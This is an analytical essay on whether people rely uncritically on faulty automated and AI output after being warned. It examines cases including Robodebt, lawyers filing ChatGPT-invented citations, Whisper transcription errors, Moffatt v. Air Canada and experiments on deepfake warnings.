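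This result comes close to the general claim, because the students followed nearly two thirds of the false alerts even though they had a warning, an authoritative reference and an instruction to use it. Many of those who overrode a false alert mentioned the reference in their reasons, so checking it evidently worked for at least some students.

However, the warning understated how often the alerts were wrong. The students had read that the alerts were "highly accurate", but they were wrong for half of the patients who had them. Leaving out a medicine that may be dangerous can also look like the cautious choice, especially to a student who cannot tell whether the alert is right. The study measured the students' decisions, not their use of the reference, so it is unclear how many skipped the check and how many misunderstood what they read. When the students had the same reference but no alerts,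 they missed half of the unsafe medicines.

If both kinds of error are equally bad, the alerts would still be worth having as long as they were right for more than about two thirds of patients. Students with alerts would then make fewer errors overall than students without them.

Practising doctors, by contrast, have a reputation for dismissing alerts. *Development of a context model to prioritize drug safety alerts* cites a 2006 review in which doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many alerts are false alarms, and a doctor who sees enough of these may stop reading the alerts, a problem known as alert fatigue. The students saw only a few alerts, so they had no time to develop alert fatigue.

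A high override rate suggests that people don't do whatever a program recommends, but it doesn't show that they think critically about the recommendations, since a doctor can dismiss every alert without checking any of them. The same doctor may also take the absence of an alert as a sign that a prescription is safe, and override rates don't measure that kind of reliance.

### Michigan's fraud findings

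The doctors and students made the final decision themselves, so they could have caught the computer's mistakes. In Michigan, the state unemployment agency took people out of many decisions. Its Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided whether people qualified for benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. According to Government Technology, it ran without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015 and falsely accused about 20,000 people, as the agency later acknowledged. Bridge Michigan reports that the system's designers meant it to work without human oversight.

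Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and that a state review of some of them found 93% were wrong. That rate covers only the reviewed cases, so it cannot be applied to all 53,633. Government Technology mentions about 28,000 further findings in which people had some involvement, with a lower but still significant error rate. People may have caught some of the errors, or these cases may have been different to begin with.

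There is little sign that anyone warned the agency about false accusations early on. A September 2014 report by the firm CSG noted that older cases with converted data were complicated, but it was discussing the backlog of work. On 10 August 2015, three days after the period without human backup ended, Michigan Public (2015) described a growing number of critics, including the law professor Steve Gray, who said that MiDAS had replaced human adjudicators. State officials were still praising the system for saving money and rooting out fraud.

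That autumn the agency said that employees would start double-checking the findings, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). The state Auditor General's audit found that the agency also needed to explain better to people why it had accused them. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context* (2023) announces that the agency has since chosen a $78 million system called uFACTS to replace its claims technology.

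MiDAS is therefore a poor example of people trusting a computer's output after a warning. No caseworker read the wholly automated findings and decided to accept them. The managers who approved this arrangement did rely on the system in a broader sense, and they can be criticized for running it without checks on such serious accusations. But the public record does not establish that they knew at the time how often it was wrong, and without anyone reviewing the findings, they lacked one of the main ways to find out.

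### Australia's Robodebt

Officials had much clearer warnings in the Australian scheme Robodebt. The Department of Human Services used it to recover supposed overpayments from people on welfare benefits, who had to report their income every fortnight. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* explains that the department took each person's annual income from tax records and averaged it.

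Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, the student's $26,000 in earnings comes to $1,000 a fortnight. The student therefore seems to have hidden $1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefits, and receives a demand for money they don't owe. Averaging is accurate only for people with steady incomes, which people on benefits often don't have.

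The early dates below come from LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings*, and the later ones from *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by the Australian regulator APRA.

| Date | What officials knew or did |
|---|---|
| June 2014 | The Department of Human Services outlined the scheme in a minute that identified no legal obstacle |
| November 2014 | The Department of Social Services received legal advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation" |
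| January 2015 | The human services minister received a brief that mentioned a possible need to change the law |
| End of 2016 | The scheme was under heavy public criticism |
| November 2019 | The government announced that it would stop raising debts solely on the basis of averaging |

Social Services had the clearest early warning, in the form of legal advice, but Human Services was building the scheme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found no evidence that Social Services passed the advice on at the time. If Human Services didn't know about the advice, that became a weaker excuse the longer the scheme ran. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the scheme continued despite several inquiries and numerous tribunal decisions that rejected averaging. The commission concluded that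 the scheme had neither produced accurate results nor complied with the law.

Robodebt therefore meets the conditions better than MiDAS does. Officials had warnings, the debts were often wrong, and the department acted on averages without first establishing what people had earned in each fortnight. It is much less clear that trust in a computer contributed. The program calculated correctly, and clerks following the same rule would have produced the same false debts. The scheme had also entered the budget as a way to recover money, which gave the government a reason to keep it whether or not anyone trusted computers.

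IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the lawyer Raymond Sun, who took the commission's main message to be that there should have been "a human in the loop". A clerk ordered to apply the averaging rule would not have helped, because a reviewer needs the person's payslips and the authority to cancel the debt. The commission went further than adding a reviewer, recommending that people have a clear way to challenge automated decisions and that departments publish the rules so that independent experts could examine them. An outside expert could have spotted the fault in averaging from the rule alone.

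People who are put back into an automated process may also approve whatever it produces. A caseworker who must confirm hundreds of fraud findings is in much the same position as the Swedish family doctors, who left nearly half of the wrong labels uncorrected even though they had the tracing in front of them.

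## Language models in use

The best-documented examples of people relying on an LLM's errors involve lawyers who cited invented court cases, because judges question the lawyers and publish their answers. Journalists and official inquiries uncovered most of the other well-known incidents, but rarely found out whether the user had seen a warning or tried to check the output.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a serving cart struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because he had missed the deadline for suing. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, needed earlier rulings that would excuse the delay, but his firm's research service gave little access to federal cases.

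Schwartz tried ChatGPT instead. Castel, the judge in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), recounts that Schwartz had never used it before and assumed it was "like a super search engine". Schwartz asked it to argue that an airline's bankruptcy extends the deadline, then asked for supporting cases, and it made them up. His colleague Peter LoDuca read the brief only for style, then signed it and filed it on 1 March 2023.

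Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cases. Castel could not find several of them either, and in April ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written. One of these, "Varghese", starts as a claim over a man's death and turns into a different man's complaint about an overbooked flight. On 25 May Schwartz first admitted that the cases came from ChatGPT. Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty.

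*Mata* fits the four conditions badly, although it is the most famous example of people trusting a chatbot blindly. When Schwartz wrote the first brief, the output was poor, he relied on it and he did little to check it. ChatGPT displayed a general warning in 2023, but Castel's findings of fact do not establish that Schwartz had read it. By April, his opponents and the judge had given him much better warnings, which were about these particular cases. He had also looked for "Varghese" but could not find it. Schwartz testified that he "just never thought it could be made up". Castel did not believe that he had remained so trusting until May, and found that the lawyers had deliberately avoided learning the truth. If Castel was right, the fake cases stayed in the record because the two lawyers were hiding a mistake.

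Schwartz could have checked the citations cheaply, since he knew of free websites that display a ruling when someone enters its citation. Suppose a brief has 20 citations, each takes two minutes to look up, and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, so that looking them all up costs $200. If the chatbot invents one citation in 100, there is an 18% chance that the brief contains at least one fake. With a $5,000 penalty, the expected loss is about $900, assuming the court notices. Looking up the citations is worthwhile if the chatbot invents more than about one in 500. Reading the cases to see whether they support the argument takes much longer.

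### Lawyers who had already been caught

Raja Rajan, a business lawyer from Cherry Hill, New Jersey, received an unusually clear warning about ChatGPT in *Bunce v. Visual Technology Innovations* (2025). Judge Kai Scott of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania fined him $2,500 for two motions that ChatGPT had written and ordered him to take a one-hour course on AI and legal ethics. The motions cited two cases that did not exist, one that was irrelevant and two that were no longer good law. A friend had suggested ChatGPT, and Rajan told the court that he had never in his "wildest dreams" thought it could invent cases.

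In February 2026 Rajan filed another brief in the same lawsuit, with six false citations, including one to a case that did not exist. A standing order from Scott required anyone who used AI for legal citations to disclose it and certify that they had verified every citation. Rajan told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*A federal judge sanctioned a Cherry Hill attorney for filing a brief*, 2026) that he had been short of time, so he had one chatbot write the brief and asked another to verify the citations. In a second ruling in *Bunce v. Visual Technology Innovations*, Scott (2026) fined him $5,000 and pointed out that he could have asked for more time.

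All four conditions hold here, because Rajan skipped the check that the order called for. But he did not trust the first chatbot completely, or he would have had no reason to consult a second. He argued that the standing order had not clearly required "human verification only", but this did not persuade Scott. He seems to have known that the citations needed checking and settled for a quick, unreliable check.

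Steven Feldman, a solo practitioner, continued to file false citations while a judge was deciding what to do about the earlier ones. The first were in a June 2025 brief that Failla, in *Opinion and Order*, called "peppered with false citations". According to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*, Feldman included more in a new brief and in his response when the court asked why it should not punish him. He argued that "only" 14 out of 60 cases were hallucinations. Looking up five of those 60 at random would have given about a 75% chance of finding at least one fake.

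The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) quotes Failla as writing that Feldman "was not dissuaded by Court orders or the threat of sanctions". She entered a default judgment, so his client lost the case. She also found that few of his explanations were true, which makes it hard to know what he believed about the citations when he filed them.

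Other lawyers have repeated the mistake in documents meant to correct it. Masnick's *ai hallucinations*, a collection of posts on the news site Techdirt, reports that lawyers from the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, filed a corrected brief that contained more fake cases. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. His correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court fined him $2,500. The New York State Bar Association's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* describes a case in which more than half of the fabricated cases reached the court after the defendant knew about the problem.

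Courts and professional bodies have also warned lawyers in general. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit declined to adopt a special rule on AI but announced that "I used AI" would not excuse an offence (*Court Decision on Proposed Rule*). In a February 2026 ruling on one such brief, the same court considered it too late for any lawyer to plead ignorance of the risks (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, 2026). In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), England's High Court reviewed the existing guidance for lawyers and concluded that guidance alone was insufficient. Nobody knows how many of the lawyers who filed fake citations had read any of these warnings.

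Some people rely on AI output even after severe and specific warnings. It is unclear how common this is, because a lawyer who was fined once and then started checking the output does not appear in a second ruling. To find out whether sanctions work, a researcher would have to follow every sanctioned lawyer who still uses AI and count those who offend again.

### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started a database of such rulings in April 2025. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, put the total at 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. Most involve people who represented themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

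Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* normally includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, though he makes some exceptions. He doesn't try to track every fake citation or every use of AI in court. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) also includes suspected and disputed incidents. People representing themselves account for 64% of its entries, lawyers and law-firm teams for 18%, and mixed or unclear cases for the rest. Lee cautions that these percentages do not show which group makes more errors, because that depends on how many documents each group files.

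The number of cases Charlotin logged fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in roughly the first eight weeks of the fourth. In February the Fifth Circuit had said the problem was getting worse. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools. If he is right, users may be checking no more carefully than before. The remaining errors may also be harder for courts to notice. Hicks describes AI-written briefs that rely on rulings later set aside or cite a real case for a point it does not make. A tool that only confirms that a case exists will not catch either error.

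Calculating the failure rate requires knowing the total number of AI-assisted filings. The 1,273 cases from the first three quarters of 2026 would be 1.3% of 100,000 such filings but about 0.01% of ten million, and nobody knows which figure is closer to the true rate. AI is common in legal work. Hicks cites one survey in which most legal professionals used general-purpose AI tools for work, and another in which 96% of summer associates at law firms used AI at work. Charlotin does not think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

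Most lawyers who use AI have probably never had a court rule against them for it. Some check their citations, some got correct ones by luck, and some filed fakes that nobody noticed. The database can't be used to tell these groups apart. Measuring the rate of uncritical reliance would require finding all the lawyers who had read a warning and then received a bad citation, and counting how many filed it unchecked.

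Scientific papers offer a better count of the errors, because Yin audited references whether or not anyone had complained about them. Hallucinated references were especially common in papers by small and early-career teams. This might reflect inexperience, heavier use of AI or fewer co-authors to spot a mistake. An audit of finished papers cannot show what their authors had read or checked.

### Deloitte's references and an invented football match

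In July 2025 Australia's employment department published a review by the consultancy Deloitte of the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department had agreed to pay about A$440,000 for it. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from the court case over Robodebt.

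The department published a corrected version in October, in which Deloitte disclosed that it had used GPT-4o. Deloitte also agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department maintained that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed, which would mean that the false references had not affected any conclusion. But Deloitte had replaced single fake references with several real ones, which suggested to Rudge that the original claims had not rested on any particular source.

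Deloitte almost certainly knew that LLMs invent references, since it advises other companies on AI. But it has not published who checked the report or how, so the fourth condition is a guess. In November 2025 a Canadian news site found false citations in a Deloitte report on health staffing for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador. Deloitte had finished that report by May, before the Australian errors came to light, so it doesn't show the firm ignoring its own experience.

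A British police force made a similar mistake with more immediate consequences. In October 2025 a safety committee in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa, on the advice of West Midlands Police. The force's intelligence report mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. Chief Constable Craig Guildford told Members of Parliament that the force did not use AI and that the error came from a Google search. In January 2026 he wrote to correct this, saying the error came from Microsoft's Copilot.

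Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, reviewed the advice and found several other inaccuracies. He concluded that the force had shown confirmation bias, looking for evidence to support a ban it already favoured. The home secretary said she had no confidence in Guildford, who retired that month.

Confirmation bias explains the error at least as well as faith in Copilot does. People who want a certain conclusion may accept support for it from a chatbot, a newspaper or a rumour. To tell the explanations apart, we would need to know whether the officers would have accepted an answer from Copilot that Maccabi's supporters were harmless just as quickly. Checking a fixture list would have exposed the invented match in about a minute, but would not have corrected the other inaccuracies.

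### New York City's business chatbot

In October 2023 New York City launched a chatbot to answer business owners' questions about the city's rules. The Markup (2024) tested it and reported in *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* that it wrongly told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips. It also told shopkeepers they could refuse cash, although the city had outlawed cashless shops in 2020.

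The page carried a warning that the chatbot "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". But the chatbot was also an official city service, and when a reporter asked whether its answers were suitable as professional business advice, it replied that they were. After the article appeared, the city left the chatbot running and strengthened the warning, telling people not to treat the answers as legal advice. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and announced he would close it to save money.

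The incident is good evidence that a poor system carried a warning, but it does not show whether users relied on the system anyway. The wrong answers came from journalists' tests, and The Markup did not report that any shopkeeper had followed one. The city's own conduct is closer to reliance after a warning. Its officials knew about specific errors from March 2024 and continued to offer the chatbot to the public for almost two years. This was an unusual kind of reliance, because the officials were not acting on the answers themselves.

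### Transcripts of medical visits

Whisper is an OpenAI model that turns speech into text. Like an LLM, it generates text piece by piece, and it sometimes produces sentences that nobody spoke. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues found invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of the audio clips they tested. About 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they added violence or a false claim about a person. Inventions were more likely in clips with long pauses, which is a problem for patients who speak with difficulty.

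OpenAI advises against using Whisper in high-risk settings where errors could seriously affect decisions. Burke and Schellmann of the Associated Press reported in October 2024 that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems were nevertheless using a tool based on it. Nabla, which makes the tool, had adapted Whisper to medical language and estimated that the tool had transcribed seven million visits. The company acknowledged that Whisper could hallucinate and said it was working on the problem.

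The four conditions apply to different people here. OpenAI addressed its advice to developers such as Nabla, but the person who relied on a transcript was usually a doctor, who may never have seen the advice. Doctors had to review and approve the notes, but Nabla deleted the recordings, for what it called data safety reasons, so doctors could check a note only against their own memory of the visit. A doctor who approved a false sentence may have checked the note as well as the tool allowed.

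Burke and Schellmann did not identify a patient injured by such an error, possibly because doctors corrected the errors or because nobody traced the harm. In March 2025 OpenAI released newer transcription models, which it described as more accurate. This makes the 2024 error rate a poor guide to tools that have since switched to them, but doctors still don't have the recordings.

### The Minab school strike

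The deadliest incident that people have linked to over-reliance on AI is poorly understood. During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, a strike hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children. American forces were using Maven, a targeting system from Palantir. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed over-reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

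Palantir denies there is any evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and that a human makes the final decision, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

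None of the four conditions is settled. The ignored warnings might have been about the software, the age of the data or the building itself, and only a warning about the software would concern an AI system. If the target list was out of date, officers working from paper could have made the same mistake. Investigators have also not published what the people who approved the strike saw, how long they had or whether they could have checked. Until all this is known, the strike is not evidence for or against the claim that people follow AI uncritically.

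### Whether a warned user is to blame

A company that has warned its users may feel that any further mistakes are their own fault. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The user had a warning that the output could be wrong.
2. The user could have checked the output at a reasonable cost.
3. Anyone who has such a warning and such a check, and acts without checking, is at fault for the harm that follows.
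4. Whoever supplied the system did everything they owed the user by giving the warning.

The first three premises imply that the user is at fault. It takes the fourth to reach the conclusion that nobody else is.

#### The lawyers

American courts punish lawyers for fake citations without relying on the first premise. Under Rule 11 of the federal court rules, anyone who signs a document certifies that they have reasonably inquired into the law behind it. Scott explained that negligence breaks the rule, and that judges may punish lawyers for what they should have known. Rajan was therefore at fault in 2025, even though ChatGPT's fake citations surprised him. His earlier fine mattered in 2026 because it showed that he needed a stronger deterrent.

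Judges disagree about how much difference a prior warning should make. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a 2026 ruling in which three Third Circuit judges reprimanded a lawyer over eight bad citations. Two of them decided against a heavier penalty, partly because their court had not yet addressed AI. The third, Jane Roth, favored a heavier penalty, arguing that lawyers have always had to verify what they submit.

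The second premise is easy to accept for a lawyer, who can look a case up for free and is trained to read it. It is harder to accept for the people without lawyers who make up most of Charlotin's database. They have the same duty under Rule 11 and can find out whether a case exists, but judging whether it supports their argument is harder, and many of them turned to a chatbot because they could not afford a lawyer.

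The lawyers' sanctions do not test the fourth premise, because the judges had to decide whether the people who signed the documents had done their duty, and no AI company was a party. Even so, the person who typed the prompts was not the only one to be blamed or to lose out. Castel penalised LoDuca, who had not used ChatGPT, and held the law firm jointly responsible. Feldman's client lost its case because of citations that its lawyer had failed to check.

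#### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that a passenger could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

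In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, rejected this and found that the airline had negligently misinformed its customer, Moffatt. Air Canada also pointed out that the right answer was elsewhere on its website, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. Rivers awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

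The second premise holds for Moffatt, who could have reached the correct policy in one click, but the first does not, since the decision mentions no warning beside the chatbot. People are not at fault for skipping an easy check if they have no reason to think they need it. The lawyers' case differs mainly because they have a duty to check even a source they trust.

Blanchard and colleagues infer from *Moffatt* and the lawyers' cases that responsibility seems to depend on how organisations and professionals verify AI output, not merely on whether they disclosed that it might be wrong. That is a fair reading of the lawyers' cases, but *Moffatt* supports it less, because Air Canada had given no warning for the tribunal to find inadequate. A notice reading "This chatbot makes mistakes about fares; see our fares page" would have answered Rivers's question about which part of the site to believe,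 and the result might have been different.

In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a court in the US state of Georgia rejected a defamation claim against OpenAI, partly because a reasonable reader who had seen the company's warnings would not have taken ChatGPT's answer as fact. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the answer falsely said that the claimant, the radio host Mark Walters, had been accused of embezzlement. Riehl had seen OpenAI's warnings and heeded them. He doubted the answer, confirmed that it was false and did not publish it.

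*Walters* gives the fourth premise only limited support, because the reader had not been misled and the court was deciding whether a third person had been defamed, not what a company owes a customer who follows its advice.

A warning should shift responsibility to users only to the extent that it helps them avoid the error. After The Markup's tests, New York City could have told shopkeepers that its chatbot gave wrong answers about tips and cash. A shopkeeper who ignored that notice would have had little excuse. But one who had read only that the answers might be inaccurate would have known less than the officials did, and it is hard to see why that shopkeeper should bear all the blame.

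## Generated pictures and video

It is less obvious what it means to rely on a picture, because a picture contains no explicit claim. Suppose a history textbook includes a generated picture of Roman soldiers with the wrong kind of buckle. One pupil copies the buckle into a project on Roman equipment, taking the picture as evidence of what real buckles looked like. Another forgets the picture, but a year later picks out a similar buckle in a museum quiz. The publisher printed the picture without looking at it closely.

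Only the pupils have formed a belief from the picture. The publisher may have no opinion about Roman buckles and may have used the picture only to fill half a page. That is careless, but it does not show that the publisher trusted the image generator.

### Stable Diffusion's financial managers

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested whether Stable Diffusion's pictures influence people's later judgements. They prompted version 2.1 for headshots of a financial manager. Of the 100 pictures they used, 85 showed White men, although men of all races hold 44.3% of such jobs in the United States.

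The 100 participants each did 100 rounds of a task. In each round, they saw photographs of six real people (a White, an Asian and a Black man, and a White, an Asian and a Black woman) and clicked on the one they thought most likely to be a financial manager. Half of the participants then watched 100 screens that each showed three of the generated pictures for 1.5 seconds, while the other half watched abstract patterns. Everyone then did another 100 rounds of the task.

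| Chose the White man | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Saw Stable Diffusion's pictures | 32.4% | 38.2% |
| Saw abstract patterns | 28.4% | 27.3% |

The two changes differ by 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1 to 13). The pictures therefore seem to have had an effect, which a follow-up experiment replicated, but its size is uncertain. Participants moved only about a ninth of the way from their original 32% towards the pictures' 85%, though the two percentages do not measure quite the same thing.

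The researchers told participants that the pictures came from Stable Diffusion and briefly described the program, which amounts to a provenance label. They report no warning that the pictures over-represented White men or were unreliable in any other way, so the experiment does not show people disregarding a warning. They had also replaced pictures that had distortions or unclear faces, which left participants few visible signs of poor quality.

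It is also unclear how much of the effect was due to AI. Stock photographs with the same proportions might have had the same effect, and some participants may have guessed what the researchers expected. Glickman and Sharot measured the effect immediately and did not establish how long it lasts.

Another of their experiments does suggest that an AI label can increase influence. Participants saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more happy or more sad. They then saw a second opinion and could change their answer. When an AI disagreed with them, they changed 32.7% of their answers if they knew it was an AI, and 16.8% if the researchers had told them it was a person. When a person disagreed with them, they changed 31.8% of their answers if the opinion was labelled as AI, and 11.3% if it was not. Telling people that something comes from AI may therefore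 make them more likely to rely on it, at least for tasks they expect AI to do well.

People may also fail to notice the influence, and so have no reason to check for it. In a third experiment, 120 people estimated what share of moving dots were travelling right, working with an accurate program, a noisy one and one that overestimated the share by 25 percentage points on average. They thought the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, but by the researchers' measures the two had influenced them equally. The biased program raised their own estimates by only about two percentage points.

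There is very little evidence on whether quality warnings change how people use Stable Diffusion's pictures. Glickman and Sharot propose that awareness of bias might reduce its effect, but leave this for future research. Stable Diffusion's model card lists several faults, but listing them does not show whether users who read them become more careful.

A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could show participants a mix of accurate and inaccurate generated pictures of Roman soldiers, and warn half the participants, chosen at random, that the generator often gets equipment wrong. They could then ask everyone about the equipment, offer a museum catalogue, and record who opened it.

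### A confession known to be fake

The best evidence on warnings about realistic AI imagery concerns deepfakes, which are AI-made videos that appear to show people doing or saying things they did not. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. The experiments did not use Stable Diffusion.

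In the first two experiments, Americans watched a one-minute video, seemingly filmed in secret in a bar, in which a fictional local official, John Carter, admitted to taking a bribe. The researchers made the fake version by swapping one actor's face for another's. In the third experiment, British participants watched a fictional vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, confess to eating a burger. Software generated that video after training on a three-minute clip of the actor telling an unrelated story.

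Some participants first read that "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". In the second experiment, others read only that deepfakes exist. In the first two experiments, a control group watched the bar video with slot machine noise covering the incriminating words. Participants then rated the person's guilt from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with "impossible to say" in the middle, and explained their rating.

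The table shows how many thought the person guilty and gave the video's content as a reason.

| Video | No warning | Told that deepfakes exist | Told that this video was fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, fake | – | – | 53.3% |
| Experiment 2, fake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Experiment 2, real | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Experiment 3, fake | 87.5% | – | 56.0% |
| Experiment 3, real | 83.3% | – | 78.9% |

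In the control groups, the figures were 12.0% and 10.4%. The warning that the video was fake therefore removed about half of the video's influence in the second experiment. Across the three experiments, 84 of the 159 people who saw a fake video with this warning still judged the person guilty because of the video.

Some of the 84 may not have believed the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky also looked at people who had been warned and said that the video was a deepfake. About half of them still judged the person guilty because of the video (28 of 52, 21 of 47 and 15 of 30). However, the scale allowed tentative answers, and in the first experiment these people's average guilt rating was 0.87, just below "maybe yes".

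When participants who thought the video was fake explained why, more of them mentioned something in the video, such as visual defects, than mentioned the warning. They had apparently checked the video for themselves rather than simply accepting the warning.

The general warning did not make people more likely to call the video a deepfake, but it lowered the average guilt rating from 2.14 to 0.73 for the fake video and from 2.18 to 1.49 for the real one. The drop was larger for the fake video, but the experiment was too small to establish that the warning helped people tell the two apart. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding general warnings because they may make people cynical about genuine videos.

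#### Objections

Clark and Lewandowsky's main caveat is that participants may have misunderstood the task. John Carter is a fictional person, and the deepfake of him exists only within the fiction, so participants had to work out that a confession could be false inside an invented story. Some may have accepted the confession as part of the plot, as they would when watching a film. The researchers therefore can't rule out that inattention to the difference between the story and the fake within it explains part of the effect. They point out that nobody's written explanation showed such confusion, but a person who had missed the difference would be unlikely to mention it.

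Another problem is that the attention check may have excluded viewers who sensibly ignored the fake confession. In the first two experiments, the researchers excluded people who could not say where Carter had hidden the money. A viewer who stopped listening on learning that the video was fake would have failed this check. It excluded 29 people from the first experiment. If all 29 were warned viewers who had stopped listening, including them would lower the share who relied on the video from 53% to 38%.

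*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), a larger project by some of the same researchers, partly addresses the worry about the fiction. It reports two experiments with 1,250 people each. Participants read about a hit-and-run crash, and most then watched a deepfake in which a witness accused a local politician. The story now included other statements about the crash, which the control group read without seeing any video. The warning again reduced the video's influence, but warned viewers still thought the politician guiltier than the control group did.

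Some of that remaining influence may be reasonable, because the warning described the content as "likely to be false", which leaves a small chance that the accusation is true. The scoring in the first experiment also exaggerated the influence. Participants summarised the crash in their own words, and a summary that reported the accusation as unconfirmed scored higher for guilt than one that did not mention the politician. There was still an effect in the second experiment, which used only ratings.

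Spearing and colleagues also tried discrediting the witness, for example by mentioning past fraud convictions. This lowered guilt ratings but did not make the warning work better. Together, the warning and the convictions removed only about half of the influence that the video had when there was no warning and the witness was described as a respected doctor.

#### "Fake" is not "poor quality"

People who learn that a video confession is fake have no reason to give it any weight, however convincing it looks. If they learn instead that an image generator often gets details wrong, they can still reasonably trust the parts it usually gets right, but they need to check the others. Technical improvements reduce errors of detail but make a deepfake more likely to mislead.

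The deepfake experiments therefore do not show how users of Stable Diffusion would respond to a warning about its accuracy. They suggest that a warning can fail to remove a video's influence even when people believe the warning. Participants also had no independent source to check, and they could heed the warning only by disregarding the video.

### Why enhancement invents detail

Outside the laboratory, the clearest examples of people relying on AI pictures are cases where they asked a chatbot to sharpen a blurry photograph of a suspect or remove the suspect's mask. The chatbot invents much of the detail it appears to recover.

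Suppose a camera records a square of 16 pixels as a single pixel with their average brightness. If each original pixel can have any of 256 shades, there are 256¹⁶ possible squares but only 256 possible averages. On average, about 10³⁶ different squares produce the same blurry pixel, and that pixel doesn't show which one was in front of the camera. Researchers call such a problem "ill-posed", and *Robust Face Super-Resolution and Recognition Through Multi-Feature Aggregation in Diffusion Models* (2026) gives this as the reason fine detail and a reliable identity are so hard to recover.

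A diffusion model fills the gap with what it has learned from other pictures. It starts from noise, as usual, but the blurry photograph now guides each step. Ideally, it would choose among sharp pictures according to

$$P(\text{sharp} \mid \text{blurry}) \;\propto\; P(\text{blurry} \mid \text{sharp}) \times P(\text{sharp})$$

The first term on the right is the chance that the sharp picture would produce this blurry one. The second is how common such a sharp picture is, judging by the training data. When a mask hides the mouth, almost any mouth fits the photograph equally well, so the result depends mainly on the second term and the model draws a typical mouth. The picture may be a good guess about people in general, but it is useless for identifying the person in the photograph.

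The limit also applies to image generators that don't use diffusion. In December 2024, xAI introduced an image model for its chatbot Grok that it described as predicting a picture piece by piece, much as an LLM predicts text. Such a model has no more information about the hidden mouth than a diffusion model.

Real tools also change things that the photograph does show. *Hallucination Score* (2025) found that the outputs of leading enhancement models often contain significant hallucinations, and that the standard measures of image quality often miss them. *VHA* (2026) offers a better test, in which a model answers the same questions about the enhanced picture and the true sharp one. But someone trying to identify a suspect can't use this test, because they don't have the true sharp picture.

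An easier check is to run the enhancement several times. If the face changes between runs, the photograph did not determine it. A face that stays the same is only weak evidence that the photograph did, because the model may have a strong tendency to generate that face anyway.

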